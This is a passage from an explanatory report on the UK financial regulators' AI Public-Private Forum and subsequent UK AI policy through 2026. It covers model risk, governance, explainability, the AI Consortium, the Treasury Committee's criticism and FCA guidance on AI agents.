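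Members gave no examples of AI models causing a systemic problem, and acknowledged in the Bank of England's final report that some of these risks were poorly understood. Their main remedy was for firms to monitor their models' wider effects. This would help with models inside one firm, but a firm cannot see its competitors' models, so it cannot tell whether they are all about to sell. Members also raised the idea of monitoring the whole system, but left open who would do it.

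### New guidance and the EU's definition of AI

Members also debated whether AI needed its own guidance on model risk. Several supported guidelines specific to AI, but according to the Bank of England's June minutes, the dominant view across different countries was that existing frameworks could be improved. Explainability and fairness were the areas most likely to need more guidance. Some members discussed a "sandbox", where firms can test new products under a regulator's supervision.

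The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Members liked its documentation requirements and its narrow definition of high-risk uses, but thought its definition of AI could cover any statistical model, even ordinary least squares regression, a basic method economists have long used to fit a straight line to data.

The draft's wording supports them, since its list of AI techniques included "statistical approaches", according to Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The same briefing reported concerns that the definition was too broad and might contain loopholes. But a customer wrongly refused by a simple regression is no better off than one wrongly refused by a neural network, so there is a case for covering both when the decision matters.

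Members suggested defining AI by signs of complexity, such as hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training a model. This would exclude ordinary least squares but would not separate AI neatly from statistics, because some slightly more advanced forms of regression also have hyperparameters.

The final Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs from the input it receives. In July 2025 the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* placed some systems connected with "linear or logistic regression" outside the definition, on the grounds that they do not go beyond basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that this exemption covers only systems for improving mathematical optimisation, and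 that a regression used to decide who gets public benefits is still within the law. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

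## The governance meeting, the final report and what regulators did next, October 2021 to 2026

The forum's fourth and last meeting, on 1 October 2021, was about governance, meaning who in a firm decides how to use AI, who checks it and who answers for the results. Ramsden argued that AI differs from other new technologies because it can increasingly make decisions on its own, which can reduce or even remove human judgement. This is awkward for UK financial regulation, which relies on holding boards and named managers to account. According to the Bank of England's minutes, Ramsden also thought most boards lacked technology expertise, so they might struggle to question their specialists.

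In 2021 this was mainly a worry about the future. Members noted in the final report that most AI applications in UK finance added to existing methods, and that a person was usually still involved at some stage.

### Responsibility inside the firm

Members agreed that a central body in each firm should set AI standards and business areas should apply them. For example, a bank's central committee might require a bias test for every lending model. The head of credit would be responsible for making sure the models passed it, and for the lending decisions.

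Participants disagreed about whether one senior manager, such as a chief AI officer, should be responsible for the central standards, or several, such as the chief data officer and the head of model risk management. A single person is easier for a regulator to question. But some of the standards, such as telling customers about automated decisions, apply whether or not a firm uses AI, so a chief AI officer might duplicate someone else's work.

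Several members favoured a "production line", in which each team signs off its own part of a model. Many problems start with small technical choices, such as which data to train on, that senior managers never see. Sign-offs would connect those choices to senior managers. They might not reveal a problem that arises only when the parts are combined, so one member suggested adding executive committees to review the whole model's performance, legality and ethics.

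According to the minutes, the meeting also considered whether some AI systems should have legal personality, meaning that they could hold rights and duties, as a company does. It concluded that they should not, because current systems were not advanced enough and the change could weaken human accountability. It said liability should stay with the people and organisations that create the model.

### "Reasonable steps" and bought-in models

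Under the SM&CR, regulators can act against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The minutes suggest that, for AI, these steps might include ethics training, good documentation, risk controls and clear reporting lines. People overseeing a model should also understand it well enough to notice drift or wrong results, and be able to overrule it.

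If a lender's model starts refusing too many good applicants, a head of credit who had set a limit on refusals, checked the figures monthly and stopped the model when refusals exceeded it would have a strong defence. The defence would be weaker for someone who had approved an ethics policy but never looked at the results, although both could point to something on the list. In the Bank of England's final report, members acknowledged that "reasonable steps" is a matter of judgement, but they did not settle how much a senior manager personally needs to understand.

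Responsibility is harder to assign when the model comes from a vendor, because many clients retrain it on their own data, which makes it less clear who caused a fault. One member warned that civil society groups want technology companies to take on more of the responsibility that contracts usually leave with clients. The EU's draft AI Act would have held both vendor and client accountable for credit-scoring models.

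Members suggested that contracts should set duties for both sides and require regular monitoring, and that firms should keep enough expertise to be an "intelligent client". The advice is sensible, but a small lender may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large technology company.

### Explanations for specialists and customers

Developers, compliance teams and regulators need to know how a model reached its decisions and whether it is reliable. The minutes mention two techniques for this. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. LIME builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases similar to the one being explained.

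Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 70% chance of repaying a loan, but gives one applicant only 40%. SHAP might attribute minus 20 percentage points to a short employment history, minus 15 to high card debt and plus 5 to a good payment record. Together these account for the 30-point difference.

The customer needs a simpler explanation, which makes clear that a model made the decision, which data it used and which factors mattered most. Members also wanted explanations that customers could act on. SHAP shows what contributed to a score, but does not directly show what would change the decision. For example, paying off the card might still leave the applicant below the lender's threshold.

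According to the minutes, transparency is less important for customers than being told the reasons for the decision in their own case. The final report suggests that the two may be equally important. In both documents, members warned that disclosing too much could help criminals evade models that detect money laundering. One member also pointed out that nobody asks for the same degree of explanation from human decision-makers, who have unconscious biases.

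### Whether to require outcome monitoring

The minutes record a question about whether regulators should require firms to measure outcomes and monitor AI's effects on the firm, consumers and markets. The answer begins with "No", on the grounds that firms already have an incentive to automate and cut costs, and that competition should pass the benefits to consumers.

This does not really answer the question, because wanting to cut costs does not give a firm reason to find every harm. A lender that wrongly refuses a small group of good customers may lose little money, and those customers may never find out why. Firms have even less reason to monitor harm to the wider market, since most of it falls on others.

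One member, however, called outcomes the main thing to monitor, including whether firms treat clients fairly. Another wanted regulators to be clearer about the outcomes they expected, though enforcing numerical measures could be difficult. Members also suggested that firms could monitor outcomes themselves, which they could do without a new requirement. In the final report, members asked regulators for more clarity on outcomes and recommended that firms try to measure harm to consumers, such as those refused credit.

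### What the final report added

The regulators published the final report on 17 February 2022, according to the Bank of England's *The AI Public-Private Forum* (2022). The governance workshops took place after the October meeting, so some of the report's new material probably came from them. One example is a cross-functional AI "council", chaired by a senior manager under the SM&CR, with members from compliance, audit, data and research.

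The report also developed the idea of an auditing regime, which members thought could build trust. Because audit standards were missing, members suggested that regulators or standards bodies set high-level principles and that each firm have more detailed standards of its own. As a first step, they preferred to collect examples of good practice rather than write another complex set of principles.

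Members proposed an industry consortium to develop common standards and solutions, and possibly an organisation to certify AI practitioners. Data science would become more of a profession, with voluntary codes of conduct. This could raise standards without new law, but firms with weak standards would be the least likely to follow voluntary codes.

Forum members mainly asked regulators to clarify how existing rules apply to AI. They wanted case studies and a list of high-risk uses, but did not want the guidance to be overly prescriptive. They also wanted regulators and industry to continue their discussions, with civil society represented.

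### The policy papers of 2022 and 2023

The clearest link between the forum and later policy is the discussion paper DP5/22, the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022). In their foreword to the final report, the co-chairs, Ramsden and Rusu, promised a paper that would build on the forum's work and consult more widely. The foreword was not part of the members' views, so this commitment came from the regulators. The paper came out that October. It explained how current rules applied to AI and asked how they might need to change, which was close to what members had requested.

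The feedback statement, FS2/23, followed in October 2023. It reported the responses to DP5/22, so its link to the forum is indirect. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, wrote that many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to safe adoption, but they wanted better coordination, continued engagement with industry and guidance that regulators would keep up to date. They were also concerned about third-party models and data. Forum members had raised most of these points, but the respondents may have reached them independently.

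The forum's connection to the PRA's model risk principles for banks, SS1/23, is less certain. The principles came out in May 2023, between the two papers, and cover all kinds of model. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that the PRA had deliberately included factors relevant to AI, but did not credit the forum. The principles resemble what members asked for in June 2021, when most preferred improving existing frameworks. But the PRA already had model risk principles for stress testing, and could have expanded them without the forum.

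### The AI Consortium

The Bank and the FCA launched their next standing group on AI, the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, on 2 May 2025. The technology had changed considerably since the forum's final report, which came out nine months before ChatGPT. The Consortium has worked mainly on generative AI, which produces text or other content, and has also discussed agents, which can carry out tasks.

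| | The forum | The Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 21 | About 30 planned; 26 in the June 2026 minutes |
| Co-chair from the Bank | Deputy governor for markets and banking | Deputy governor for financial stability |
| Duration | Twelve months | No end date in its terms |
| Main subjects | Data, model risk, governance | Explaining generative AI, reliance on a few providers, contagion between firms, unusual uses of AI |
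| Workshop topics | Followed the subjects of the meetings | Members propose them and the co-chairs vet them |

The two groups are otherwise alike. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the regulators choose them and run the secretariat. Under the Bank of England's terms for the Consortium, it will inform the regulators' approach, but they have no obligation to act on its work. The FCA's co-chair changed again in October 2025, when Sarah Pritchard handed over to David Geale, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* for that month.

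The membership has shifted towards firms that use AI. Nine of the 26 members in June 2026 worked for banks or building societies, compared with six of the forum's 21. Two worked for large technology companies, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, compared with five on the forum. No member worked for a consumer organisation, even though forum members had asked for civil society to take part.

Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Kate Rosenshine of Microsoft sat on both groups. The government named Rees an AI Champion in 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February.

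The Consortium has also given more attention to the financial system, on which the forum held no separate meeting. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members distinguished between fast and slow contagion. Fast contagion could mean many firms losing service within minutes when a shared provider fails. Similar errors spread gradually in slow contagion, and no single firm might notice, so members wanted ways to compare firms. Such comparisons would address a weakness in the forum's proposal that firms monitor their own models' wider effects.

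Members surveyed their professional contacts, and the results suggested that firms had few alternatives to the main providers of AI models and computing power, though such a sample is weak evidence for the whole sector. Members also reported that firms often classed generative AI systems as high risk under SS1/23, which made it harder to match controls to how the systems were used. They doubted that a person could always review an AI system's decisions, a safeguard the forum had relied on heavily, and suggested more testing with simulated crises.

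The co-chairs said in June that they would combine the workshops' findings in a final publication later in 2026, but it did not appear to be out by early December. They also planned a second phase of the Consortium.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

MPs on Parliament's Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025. The inquiry received 84 written submissions, plus letters from six major AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported.

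The committee had three main demands. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would bring their services to the financial sector under direct oversight. It also wanted FCA guidance by the same deadline on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much senior managers must understand about it, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The forum's list of reasonable steps had left open how much senior managers must understand.

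The Treasury Committee published the official responses on 16 April, according to its inquiry page, *AI in financial services* (2025). In the Bank's reply, Breeden rejected the "wait and see" description and pointed to the model risk principles, the Consortium, regular surveys and meetings with firms. Breeden agreed that stress tests were useful and said the Bank was analysing AI scenarios that would feed into its broader tests. The Bank was also working with other countries' authorities to simulate whether AI trading agents might herd.

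Breeden's list shows that the Bank had been active, but much of that activity was monitoring and discussion, and the committee wanted action. The committee's case was strongest on critical third parties. The regulators had published the final rules in November 2024, but by April 2026 the Treasury had still not designated any provider. The Bank could not fix this alone because the power to designate belongs to the Treasury.

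Firms also gave the Bank some support for holding back on new rules. In a letter to ministers, Breeden and Woods (2026) reported that most participants in three industry roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific guidance or rules. The participants came from firms that would have to follow the rules, so their view is weak evidence on whether consumers had enough protection.

### The FCA's review and guidance in 2026

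Sheldon Mills, who had co-chaired most of the forum's meetings, led a separate review for the FCA's board on how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and came out on 6 July 2026. In it, Mills returned to the issue Ramsden had raised in 2021 and described five roles for people as AI becomes more autonomous. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, and a consultant receives its recommendations before deciding. An approver authorises actions AI has prepared, and an observer watches the results and steps in when needed.

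Mills found the overall framework sound. No firm argued for changing the senior managers' accountability model, but many were considering how to comply with it as they automated more. His seven recommendations included monitoring the move to autonomous models and giving the FCA its own AI tools to detect risks across firms. He also wanted the FCA to reconsider which activities it regulates. About 26% of people trusted general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, but few knew that the usual routes to compensation would not apply. The FCA's board and executives are responsible for deciding on the recommendations.

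On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice based on its supervision, testing schemes and discussions with firms. In the paper, the FCA warned about overreliance on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. Forum members had asked for practical examples of this kind, but such requests were common by 2026, so the forum may have had little influence on the paper.

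The paper met the Treasury Committee's deadline for guidance, but not everyone thought it answered the committee's question about senior managers. The lawyer David Rundle argued that it shed little light on what the regulator expected (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a statement on AI agents that set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

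By then agents were common in finance, but few had much autonomy. In the regulators' October 2026 survey, 80% of firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions under human control, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22% and had broad autonomy at only 2%. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system, judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited. It warned that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even if each agent worked as intended. It also warned that it was still unclear who should compensate customers when an agent's transaction goes wrong.
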